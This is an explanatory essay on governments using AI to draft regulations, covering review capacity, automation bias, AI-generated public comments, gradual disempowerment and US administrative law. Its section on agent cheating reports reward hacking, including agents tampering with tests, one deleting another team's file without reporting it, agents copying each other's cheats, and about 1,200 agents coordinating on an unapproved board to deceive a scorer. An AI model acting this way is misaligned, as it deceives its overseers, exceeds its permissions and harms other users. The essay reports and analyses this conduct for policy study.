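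### People adapt to the rule

A robot does all the work in that model, but most rules work by changing what people do, and people respond in ways that suit them. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued, in what is now called the Lucas critique, that past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy because it was partly a response to the old one. Suppose robot companies report 40 minor collisions a month to a town that does nothing with the reports. If the town starts fining them $500 per reported collision, it should not expect to collect $20,000 a month, because the companies may drive more carefully or report only the collisions that a bystander filmed.

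Computer scientists study a version of this problem called strategic classification, in which someone publishes a test and people then spend money or effort to pass it. Say a town grants a permit worth $2,000 to any company with a safety score of at least 70, and a consultant can raise a company's score by polishing its paperwork, at $100 a point. A company with a score of 55 will pay $1,500 to get the permit, and any other company with a score above 50 but below 70 will also find it worth paying.

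A town that expects this could raise the pass mark to 90. The company at 55 would then have to pay $3,500 to reach it, so it gives up. But a company with an honest score of 75, which the town would once have accepted, now has to spend $1,500 on paperwork to pass. If better brakes were the only way to raise the score, the town would be glad to see companies spend the money.

A computer can take such reactions into account if its simulated people react as real ones would. The AI Economist's simulated workers gamed their taxes but had no way to hide income. People simulated by a language model are similarly limited, because they draw on what others have written about life under existing rules, the kind of evidence Lucas distrusted. They also have no money at stake and no accountant to help them reduce their taxes.

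In the permit office, a simulation might assume that everyone with a complex case refiles twice, when some would give up. If five of the 20 quit after their first filing, the mean wait per filing falls from 18.6 days to 17.7, so the rule looks better because it drove people away.

Designers can reduce the problem by testing a rule on real people and updating the simulation with what they do, as the Democratic AI researchers did between rounds of their game. Testing a tax or a licensing law this way is much slower and more expensive, and people may take years to find the cleverest responses.

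### Targets for writing the rules

Governments also set numerical targets for drafting itself. DOGE wanted to eliminate half of about 200,000 federal regulations, and the US Department of Transportation wanted complete drafts within 30 days. An AI system given such a target as its objective could meet it in ways nobody wanted.

In a count of regulations, a one-line rule about a form counts the same as a 300-page rule about aircraft. The easiest way to remove half the regulations is to start with the shortest, which may impose little burden. A drafter could also merge ten regulations into one and report nine fewer, with every duty still in force. Counting words instead would reward cutting definitions and examples, which may leave a business less sure what it has to do.

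Governments usually cut rules to achieve something else, such as more new businesses or cheaper housing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a simple model to show how a small reward for the means can displace the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but is possible only about once every 50 months, an average of two points a month. If each month spent on the means also earns five points, the best strategy is to stay there and never move on to the goal. Unlike in the model, a government would eventually run out of rules to cut, but it could do a lot of damage before then.

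A speed target rewards anything that shortens the measured period. A department could start counting only when the research is finished, or publish a rule on time but leave the difficult questions to later guidance. It could also choose easy subjects. It might then put off a difficult rule about pipeline failures indefinitely while its average time to publication improved.

Governments still have reason to use metrics. A three-year delay to a safety rule can lead to deaths, and a minister with no figures may not know that the rule is late. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) accepts that metrics are useful for measuring systems and motivating people, but objects to applying them naively. A 30-day target is less risky if it covers only the first draft and the time for consultation stays fixed.

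### How often AI agents cheat

The problems described so far could occur even if the software followed its instructions exactly. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, also sometimes break a task's rules to get a good score. Researchers call this reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern agents often write answers that work only for the automated tests used to check them, or tamper with the tests, sometimes despite instructions not to. It cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that in 72% of such episodes the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

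Cheating rates differ widely between models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes tests of 20 models in 25 scenarios and gives the average share of runs in which each model cheated. That share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate.

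In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An agent told to reduce the number of regulations could similarly repeal one that another agency relied on.

These were not drafting tasks, so a department can't assume that 4.1% of its drafts would involve cheating. The estimates are also imprecise (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between models mean little, but imprecision can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

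Other testers may define cheating differently. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses another AI system to detect cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because that system can miss cases. Rule B would probably pass such a check, since the office's instructions didn't prohibit refiling.

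### Human officials game targets too

People were gaming targets long before AI. In 2006 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described how English hospitals, which had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, left some waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. An official could easily have thought of Rule B. Nobody has tested a few hundred civil servants on Gray Swan's scenarios, so we can't tell whether 0.8% is better or worse than the rate in a typical government department.

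AI has some advantages over human drafters. A department can give an agent the same task 100 times before trusting it with a real one and record every step, which it can't do with a new employee. It could also ask one model to look for ways to game a rule that another model has drafted, and would probably find many loopholes before the rule took effect.

But a search through thousands of drafts is more likely to find a flaw in the measure than an official who considers five, even if nobody intends it. Gaming by people also tends to leave witnesses, such as the ambulance crews and patients who knew what was happening. Nobody would have to take part knowingly in Rule B, because the software could produce it in its ordinary work and an official could sign it without noticing the change in what the office counts.

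Revising a rule quickly makes it harder to learn from mistakes. If companies take a year to find a loophole and the rule changes every month, officials will have trouble working out which version caused the harm. A human drafting team is slow enough that complaints about one version often arrive before the next version is written.

Agents that work together can also pick up cheating from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

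Faisal reports a similar case outside a planned experiment. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test.

In Vaid's experiments, rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading, and 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty shared record, the share that cheated again was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. So a ministry that used a team of agents to draft rules would need to do more than reject a gamed draft. It could remove the draft from the shared record and start again with agents that had never seen it.

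## Can human reviewers catch what the AI gets wrong?

Officials who defend AI drafting usually promise that people will check the text. The UAE's framework has a person decide at every critical point, and the US Department of Transportation expected its staff to catch Gemini's mistakes. How well such checks work depends on how much time the reviewers have and how they use it.

### The House drafting office

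The best-documented case comes from the Office of the Legislative Counsel, which drafts legislation for the US House of Representatives. In 2026 Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. According to The Next Web's account of the interviews, congressional staff and outside groups now send the office bills they wrote with Claude or ChatGPT. Four staffers involved in drafting said this was becoming routine.

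The claim that these bills take longer to fix than to write from scratch comes from one anonymous adviser. Warren Burke, who heads the office, was more cautious in his written testimony in March 2026. He said that text drafted outside the office, whether by a human or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise, and that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload".

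A finished text can be harder to work with than a rough idea. TaxProf Blog describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about their policy choices before anyone wrote statutory language. A lawyer who receives a bill drafted by a chatbot has to infer those choices from the text. If the bill defines a state as one of the 50 states, the lawyer can't tell whether the member meant to exclude Washington DC or the chatbot's wording did so by accident.

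The office was already busy. In the two-year Congress that ended in January 2025, it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times the 10,564 that members introduced, along with 21,484 amendments. It has hired many more lawyers, but *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025) shows that their average experience fell from 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1 in April 2025. By March 2026 the office had 78 lawyers, and 58% had served less than ten years.

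Politico also cited a 72% rise in requests, which Burke did not attribute to AI. That figure covers only the first 60 days of the current Congress, when the office received 5,623 requests, up from 3,271 in the same period two years earlier. Over the first 13 months, requests rose just 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239. After the first 60 days, the office received about 6% fewer requests than in the same period two years earlier (17,616 against 18,708).

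The number of bills had also been growing long before chatbots. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–2016 Congress and 9,709 in the 2021–2022 Congress, which was nearly over when ChatGPT came out. Nobody has established how much of the office's work comes from AI, partly because staff who use it tend to keep quiet about it. But after Representative Anna Paulina Luna drew criticism for an amendment summary generated with Claude, she wrote that most staff use it and that she had told hers to double-check.

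One of the office's remedies for its backlog could let AI errors through. It now offers a "formatting only" service, which puts a member's text into the proper form without legal review. This is reasonable for clients who don't want a review, and it gives the lawyers more time for those who do. But a bill written by a chatbot could then reach the House looking just like one that a specialist had examined.

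### When three times as many drafts arrive

Suppose a review team has 300 hours a week and a careful check takes 15 hours, so the team can check 20 drafts a week. Each draft contains four errors, and a careful check finds 90% of them. Then AI makes drafting so easy that 60 drafts arrive every week. If the team divides its time equally, each draft gets five hours, which we assume is enough to find only half of the errors.

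| Drafts that arrive | What the team does | Drafts approved | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Checks each for 15 hours | 20 | 8 |
| 60 | Checks each for 5 hours | 60 | 120 |
| 60 | Checks 20 carefully and approves 40 unread | 60 | 168 |
| 60 | Checks 20 carefully and makes 40 wait | 20 | 8 |

The team has three times as many drafts to review and misses five times as large a share of the errors, so 15 times as many errors get through. It could avoid this by making 40 drafts wait each week, but the queue would keep growing, and a minister who was promised faster rules may not accept that for long.

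A real team would spend more time on the riskier drafts and do somewhat better. Better models would help too, but to get back to eight missed errors with 60 quick checks, they would have to make only about one error in every four drafts, instead of four in each.

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher concludes that agencies should use AI only as much as their capacity to review allows. The Department of Transportation's talk of "flooding the zone" suggests the opposite approach.

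Ascher also proposes that, for individual tasks, agencies should not use a model's output when checking it would take about as much effort as doing the work themselves, or more. For example, a lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule complies with one court decision by reading that decision. If the model claims that the rule complies with all relevant precedents, the lawyer would have to search those precedents again.

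*From Process to Evidence* argues that finding an omission means redoing the work. If so, having a model write a complete rule on a subject unfamiliar to the human drafter would usually fail this test. Having it write a clause that the drafter could have written, and can judge on sight, would pass.

The House office shows why people may ignore the test even if they agree with it. A congressional staffer who sends in a bill drafted by a chatbot saves time, but a lawyer in another office has to do the extra checking. The office could reduce this problem by prioritizing requests with a one-page explanation of what the bill is supposed to do.

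### How closely people check

Even reviewers with enough time may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency known as automation bias. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call an extreme form of it "cognitive surrender". They ran three experiments with more than 1,300 participants (Wharton Executive Education, 2026), who answered reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot that was sometimes wrong.

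PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people working alone answered about 46% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 71% when the chatbot was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong. In the first experiment, those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its advice was wrong.

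Professionals may be more careful in their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks suited to their jobs.

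Expertise only partly protects reviewers from an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The result may not carry over to statutes, and a product that was wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users' trust. Still, it is a reason to worry about the House office, where the share of lawyers with at least 30 years' service fell from 19% to 9% between 2018 and 2025.

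A recent experiment on legal documents had a more encouraging result. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the person sued had not responded. Before the court orders payment, its staff have about four minutes per case to confirm that the suing company's papers meet more than a dozen legal requirements. In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Some had an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and showed the supporting passages in the case file.

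Students who used the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided students and took 26% less time. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The clearest improvement was in spotting companies that requested more money than their original complaint allowed. Unaided students caught 61% of these cases and assisted students caught 94%, although there were only 18 cases.

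The court did worse than the students. In a random sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough for refusal, but the court had granted all 92. Human review can fail badly in other fields too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted into a paper. GPT-4 found it. So a ministry that adds an AI reviewer to its human ones may well catch more errors.

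The Los Angeles assistant probably worked well because it made its answers easy to check. A student could look at the highlighted date of the last payment much faster than search about 55 pages for it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but that they reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

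The House office's Comparative Print Suite makes one kind of checking easier by showing exactly how a bill would change existing law. It returns an error if it can't place a change with confidence. The office is also evaluating Microsoft Copilot. But Charlotte Lee, who helped design the suite, told Politico that the office's lawyers can't use commercial AI tools, while the members and interest groups who send them bills can.

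A new rule is harder to check than a debt case, because there is no definitive list of what it should contain, and no quotation can show that 12 miles per hour is the right limit. It may help more here to have reviewers commit to their own view first. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. A reviewer could list the exceptions a law on delivery robots needs before opening the draft. Any exception missing from the draft would then stand out.

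### Trust and rare errors

As models improve, reviewers will have more reason to trust them and may check their work less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this using language models as reviewers, so it is better evidence about using one AI to check another than about people. About 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewers knew this, they looked something up in all 40 reviews and no error got through. When the researchers told them the rate was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers always corrected the error when they looked up the relevant line, so errors got through only when they skipped that check.

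People also tend to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A lawyer who has read 50 clean drafts in a row may be in a similar position, so as errors become rarer, reviewers could become more likely to miss each one.

Airports add fake weapons to the X-ray images that their screeners inspect. A drafting office could likewise plant a few errors in its drafts and count how many its reviewers find. *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that planted errors can make detection look better than it is, but the count would still be better than assuming that review works.

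Warnings seem to have less effect than personal experience. In a survey of 380 law students for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), those who had come across invented citations said they checked more often. In *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, Ehrlich (2026) recalls expecting lawyers to learn from *Mata v. Avianca*. In that widely reported 2023 case, a US court sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts have since sanctioned dozens more lawyers for the same failure. Those sanctioned are a tiny share of American lawyers, but they knew that a judge and an opponent would read their work, which is more scrutiny than many regulations get.

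### When AI writes the comments too

Public comments can catch what official reviewers miss, such as a speed limit that makes a pavement unusable for someone in a wheelchair. AI can make those comments harder to find. In 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, Southern California's air regulator, considered rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, and the Los Angeles Times later reported that a campaign had generated them with an AI-powered platform. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the regulator. The board narrowly rejected the rules, though this doesn't show that the comments changed any votes.

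At three minutes each, 20,000 comments would take one person 1,000 hours to read, or about half a year of work. A computer can produce them in very little time, so agencies understandably want AI to sort them. But if a campaign uses software to write the comments and an agency uses software to condense them into a page, officials may think they have heard from the public when nobody has read what any member of the public wrote.

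Ascher is unsure whether this use of AI passes the checking test, but suggests trying a model on past rulemakings and comparing its summaries with the agency's own. Another option is to check whether the model catches comments that staff have independently judged significant. Both are sensible, but a model could do well on past rulemakings and still fail on a large volume of generated text, because most of the old comments came from people who weren't writing for a machine.

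An agency shouldn't discard comments simply because AI helped to write them. A shop owner with limited English can use a chatbot to explain clearly how a rule would affect the shop, and that comment may be the most useful one the agency receives. Whether a comment expresses a real person's views is more important. An agency can estimate how many do by contacting a random sample of senders. If 10% of 20,000 comments were fake, a random sample of 50 would almost certainly reveal at least one, provided that people replied.

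In principle, a US agency should give 20,000 copies of one objection no more weight than a single copy. Elected officials may still find 20,000 messages hard to ignore, which is presumably why a campaign would pay for them.

### Losing the skill to check

Lawyers learn what to look for in a draft largely by writing drafts. In the House office, the experts in each area of law also train the new lawyers, which Burke calls a "training bottleneck". He told Congress in 2025 that the workload already limited the sessions in which the office drafts with congressional staff and teaches them how legislation works. If AI adds to that workload, the experts will have even less time to train future reviewers.

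TaxProf Blog suggests that AI may be the last stage of a long decline in Congress's drafting skill. Until the mid-1990s, the House's tax committee agreed on policy before anyone wrote statutory text. The post also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which staff go back and forth with a model as they develop a policy. The model could prompt them with some of the questions Hussey used to ask, such as whether a subsidy should be a tax credit or a grant.

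Some evidence suggests that using AI doesn't immediately weaken legal reasoning. In a randomised study by four University of Minnesota professors, about 100 law students wrote a memo that combined several sources into one legal rule. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that those who used AI did 50% to 70% better. All the students then applied the rule to a new problem without AI, and those who had used AI earlier still did better. The professors had predicted the opposite, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a post by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study.

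In the last task, the students had 20 minutes to revise their own memos with AI. Many weak memos got better, but some strong ones got worse. An office that runs an expert's draft through a model as a final polish could likewise make it worse.

The tasks took less than three hours in total, so the study can't show what happens to a lawyer who hardly drafts anything for five years. Some law firms think AI is already doing harm. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* describes a report that finds dependence on AI is impairing judgement, particularly among junior lawyers. The report is fairly weak evidence, though, because it rests on interviews with 16 senior leaders and the consultancy behind it recommends retraining lawyers' habits of thought.

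Fourie and colleagues advise policymakers to keep the ability to do the work without a language model. A drafting office could do this by reserving one bill in ten for its lawyers to write unaided. This would slow the office down a little, but it would also show how many errors people make on their own, which few offices seem to know.

### Gradual loss of control

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does most of this work, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and unhappy people will have less to withhold. People may still be able to vote, but they would have to rely on voting for influence that once also came from strikes, resignations and the state's need for their taxes.

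People could also lose influence over the economy and culture in the same way, and each loss could speed up the others. For example, companies that make most of their money from AI could lobby for laws that favour it, and those laws could lead to more of the economy running on AI. This could happen even if no AI system disobeyed.

Civil servants who write a rule can object to it, slow it down or talk to a journalist, but they could lose this influence if AI does the drafting. The public learned about the Department of Transportation's Gemini plan partly because six employees spoke to ProPublica. If three officials and a model could write the same regulations, fewer people could raise the alarm. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer quoted in Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, thinks people are already "passive passengers" as AI comes to create laws, because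 the public can't question how and why officials used it.

AI could also give people more influence. Most citizens have never had much control over how laws are drafted, and few could understand a tax bill. They could use a model to learn what the bill would change for them and to help them object in time. Monique Priestley, a legislator in Vermont, already uses AI to help explain complex bills to the public. Legislatures can also go back to requiring human drafters at any time, and Politico reported that no bill voted on in either chamber of Congress had turned out to be entirely AI-written.

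The last of these points is reassuring about the present but offers little reassurance about the next ten years. A legislature can return to human drafters only if it has kept some, and it may be reluctant to slow down while other governments speed up. Kulveit and colleagues stress this competitive pressure. Whether they are right depends largely on whether people notice the loss while they can still easily reverse it. That is a good reason to keep training human drafters even if the models become better at drafting than they are.

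AI companies have started to argue about this in public. In November 2026, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, both said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report.

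Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Drafting a regulation is partly both, because an official assigns the task and can reject the draft, but the regulation governs other people. If 60 drafts arrive in a week and the official signs them all without reading them, the AI is doing some of the governing.

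## Who is answerable for a rule that an AI drafted?

An official who signs a regulation without reading it is still answerable for it, meaning that others can demand an explanation and impose a penalty if the explanation is poor. Voters and legislators hold ministers politically accountable in this way. Courts provide legal accountability by striking down rules or awarding compensation. Individual lawyers, engineers and officials are also professionally accountable, and can lose a job, a licence or their colleagues' respect.

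Suppose a US transport agency adopts Draft B as a regulation, and a robot travelling at 12 miles per hour injures a wheelchair user. A congressional committee can ask the head of the agency why the limit was so high, and a disability group can challenge the regulation in court. The engineer who proposed the limit can expect hard questions from colleagues. If a model proposed it, the committee and the court can still act, because the head of the agency approved the rule, but there may be no engineer to question. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* lists professional accountability among the things that a model lacks. The head of the agency can blame the software, and its supplier can reply that the agency approved the text.

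Such excuses have not worked well so far. A tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to disown its chatbot's advice, and South Africa's communications minister withdrew the draft AI policy after journalists found invented references in it. But public agencies lack one check that companies face, the economist Ben Zipperer told a panel in July 2026, according to Government Executive. He said a company would lose sales if its product got worse after it replaced its workers with AI. Voters rarely decide elections over a single regulation, such as one on delivery robots, so in practice holding agencies answerable depends heavily on the courts.

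### What courts ask of a regulation

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires US courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The usual test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case. The road safety agency had dropped a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts, because it expected manufacturers to choose belts that drivers would detach. The Court held that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags. It had to decide only whether the agency had reasoned properly, not whether airbags were good policy.

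*State Farm* gives four ways for a rule to fail. The examples here are for an imaginary regulation on delivery robots.

| Why the rule is arbitrary | Example in an AI-drafted rule |
|---|---|
| The agency relied on a factor that Congress did not want it to consider. | The statute mentions only safety, but the model also weighs the manufacturers' profits. |
| It ignored an important aspect of the problem. | The preamble covers collisions but not blind people's use of the pavement. |
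| Its explanation contradicts the evidence. | The preamble claims that injuries fell at 12 miles per hour, but the agency's own study found that they rose. |
| Its explanation is too implausible to be a difference of expert opinion. | The preamble claims that a 550-pound robot cannot hurt anyone. |

Ascher and Lewis, lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact, point out in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that these failures resemble the typical errors of language models. A model that loses track of a long document may leave out an important problem, and one that hallucinates may contradict the evidence. A judge could strike down a rule for either error, regardless of the judge's views on AI. Ascher and Lewis conclude that agencies expose themselves to more legal challenges when they hand work to AI.

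Agencies must also answer significant public comments and disclose the main facts behind a proposal, so that people can dispute them. When an agency relies on a mathematical model, it must explain the model's assumptions and methods. Ascher and Lewis would apply this duty to language models too, so the agency would explain how it chose the model, what it typed in, how it checked the answers and why it considers them reliable.

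The comparison works better for some uses than for others. A model that forecasts injuries at each speed supplies a fact the rule depends on, but one that tidies up an engineer's paragraph does not. The law professor Adam Crews makes a similar distinction in *Agencies, Not Courts, Should Develop Administrative Common Law for AI*. He thinks the duty to disclose could plausibly cover an AI's forecasts or its suggestions for new rules, much as it covers staff reports. It probably does not cover a tool that picks out significant comments, because the public can already read the comments. Making agencies reveal their prompts would extend the duty to something it has not covered before.

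Crews also warns that pushing for this could end the duty to disclose data altogether. Judges developed much of that duty in the 1970s, and it has little basis in the text of the APA. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court told judges not to invent extra procedures for agencies. Brett Kavanaugh, now a justice, wrote as an appeals judge that the duty conflicts with both the APA and *Vermont Yankee*.

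### Does the law require a person to think?

An AI-drafted rule might pass all these tests. Suppose a model chooses a speed limit of 8 miles per hour, cites real studies and answers every significant comment, and an official approves the rule without reading it. Ascher and Lewis argue that this would probably still be unlawful, because the APA requires agencies to think a problem through. It allows them to issue a rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", and courts have treated deliberation as part of an agency's duty. An appeals court has also warned that officials who rely on badly skewed staff summaries may fail in their duty to consider comments.

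This argument most obviously counts against DOGE's plan, which reportedly allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-written proposal to remove a rule and 0.01 seconds to review each public comment. At that rate, a person would review the 20,000 comments sent to Southern California's air regulator in 200 seconds.

But the statute's wording offers only modest support. The APA requires "the agency" to consider comments, and agencies have long divided this work among their staff and have hired contractors to summarise comments. Congress had no reason in 1946 to specify whether software could do it.

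Older cases are more helpful. In 1936 the Supreme Court heard a complaint that the Secretary of Agriculture had set prices at the Kansas City stockyards without hearing the evidence. It held that "the one who decides must hear", but allowed assistants to sift and analyse the evidence first. When the case returned in 1941, the Court added that judges should not question the Secretary about how he had reached his decision. So an official has to consider the evidence, but courts will rarely check whether he did.

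The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) observes that human minds pose much the same problem as opaque software. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency is not allowed to consider costs when it sets national air quality standards. Its officials might do so anyway, perhaps unconsciously, and then write a lawful justification. Courts usually respond by judging the agency's written reasons.

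Courts occasionally look beyond an agency's stated reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the government's stated reason appeared contrived, a conclusion based partly on internal documents. Records of a 12-minute review might similarly persuade a judge that an agency's stated reasons were not really its own. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, staff at the housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reportedly had to justify in writing any disagreement with an AI tool's recommendations on which rules to cut. That would look even worse, because an official in a hurry would have had good reason to agree with the tool.

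Ascher and Lewis also point to the duty not to prejudge a rule. A court can disqualify an official whose mind is "unalterably closed", although Ascher and Lewis know of no rulemaking challenge that has met this standard. A model told to defend a particular conclusion might be unable to do anything but defend it. Agency heads often give their lawyers the same instruction, but a lawyer can report back that the policy is indefensible.

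A firmer basis for requiring a human decision is that Congress usually gives the power to make rules to a particular official or agency. A federal appeals court held in 2004 that the Federal Communications Commission could not pass its decisions on to state regulators without permission from Congress, though it could ask outsiders for advice. A commercial chatbot has no more authority than the state regulators had. Government Executive (2025) reported that Dan Berkowitz, a former member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked how far a rule that relied on AI reasoning would be "the agency's decision". This principle requires a person to make the final choice, but an official might satisfy it by hurriedly signing what the AI drafted.

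Some lawyers want courts to review AI-drafted rules more closely without banning them. In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude propose that judges consider how much discretion Congress gave the agency, what the AI did, and whether the rule affects people's rights or safety. Both work for the Democracy Forward Foundation, a legal group that often sues the Trump administration. Under their test, a judge could mostly trust an agency that used AI to find documents for a narrow disclosure rule. A rule on robot safety, drafted entirely by AI under a law that only directed the agency to "protect pedestrians", would get the closest review.

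This makes sense, because a broad law leaves the model more choices. But it partly reverses the usual approach, since courts tend to defer more to an agency when Congress has given it broad discretion. Orbea and Froude accept that AI could improve enough to remove some of their concerns.

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, think a judge is unlikely to ask how an agency used AI if the rule has evidence behind it, answers the significant comments and gives coherent reasons, unless something else raises suspicion. If the reasons are poor, the judge will strike the rule down whether or not AI wrote them. Jones and Ünel advise agencies to have a model propose several standards with the advantages of each, and then choose for themselves. Adopting a single proposal without further explanation would be riskier, because an agency has to consider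 alternatives.

This seems more convincing as a prediction about the courts. The law does require officials to consider what they sign, but courts mostly enforce this by reviewing the quality of the officials' reasons. In another article, Ascher calls the arguments for a larger human role reasonable "albeit untested". These arguments would matter most if models became so good at writing justifications that courts could no longer tell from the reasons whether anyone had thought about the rule.

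### Hennepin County and the missing studies

On 19 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia came close to addressing this subject in *Hennepin County v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). The case was about conditions for federal grants, which are not regulations but were also subject to the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

Since 2010 Congress has paid for local programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy. Three quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous studies have found effective, and the rest to testing new ones. On 23 June 2026 the health department (HHS) invited applications on new terms, which required programmes to include abstinence education and promote "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how a healthy body works. Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants. Hennepin County in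 Minnesota, King County in Washington, a regional Planned Parenthood organisation and a sex education group sued.

Judge Christopher Cooper discussed AI in one sentence of a 61-page opinion. He wrote that, on body literacy, the notices "remarkably" cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims attached to them, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He then quoted a sworn statement filed by the plaintiffs, according to which nobody could find five of the seven articles as cited. Two seemed to be made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) credits this count to Cooper, but it came from the plaintiffs.

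The notices had many other problems. They told applicants not to "normalize" sexual activity among minors but never defined the word. A Hennepin County official said that nobody could run an effective programme to prevent teenage pregnancy "without talking about teens having sex". HHS required every programme to take the abstinence approach, despite uncontested evidence that it was generally ineffective and a separate $35 million that Congress had set aside for it. It also required programmes that were supposed to repeat proven methods to teach body literacy, though the evidence before the court suggested that no programme did both. The department had once considered anything under five years too short for a project, but it cut projects to two years without acknowledging the change.

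At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered a milder reading, under which not every programme had to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper rejected it because courts review only the reasons an agency gave when it acted. So an agency that publishes a weak justification written by a model cannot replace it in court with a better one from its lawyers.

Cooper ordered HHS not to apply the new policy while the case continues. He did not restore the cancelled grants, because he was unsure whether his court or another had the power to do so. The Planned Parenthood organisation had already begun laying off staff, and King County expected three years of research to be wasted without new money. The people who depend on a policy can therefore suffer much of the harm before a court stops it.

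The decision is a preliminary injunction, a temporary order based on which side seems likely to win, and Cooper warned that his conclusions could change. He did not find that AI had written the policy, or even that it had definitely produced the citations. His order does not restrict the use of AI, although a Techdirt headline said the court had told HHS to stop using AI to cite fake studies. Cooper would probably have ruled the same way if all seven citations had been real.

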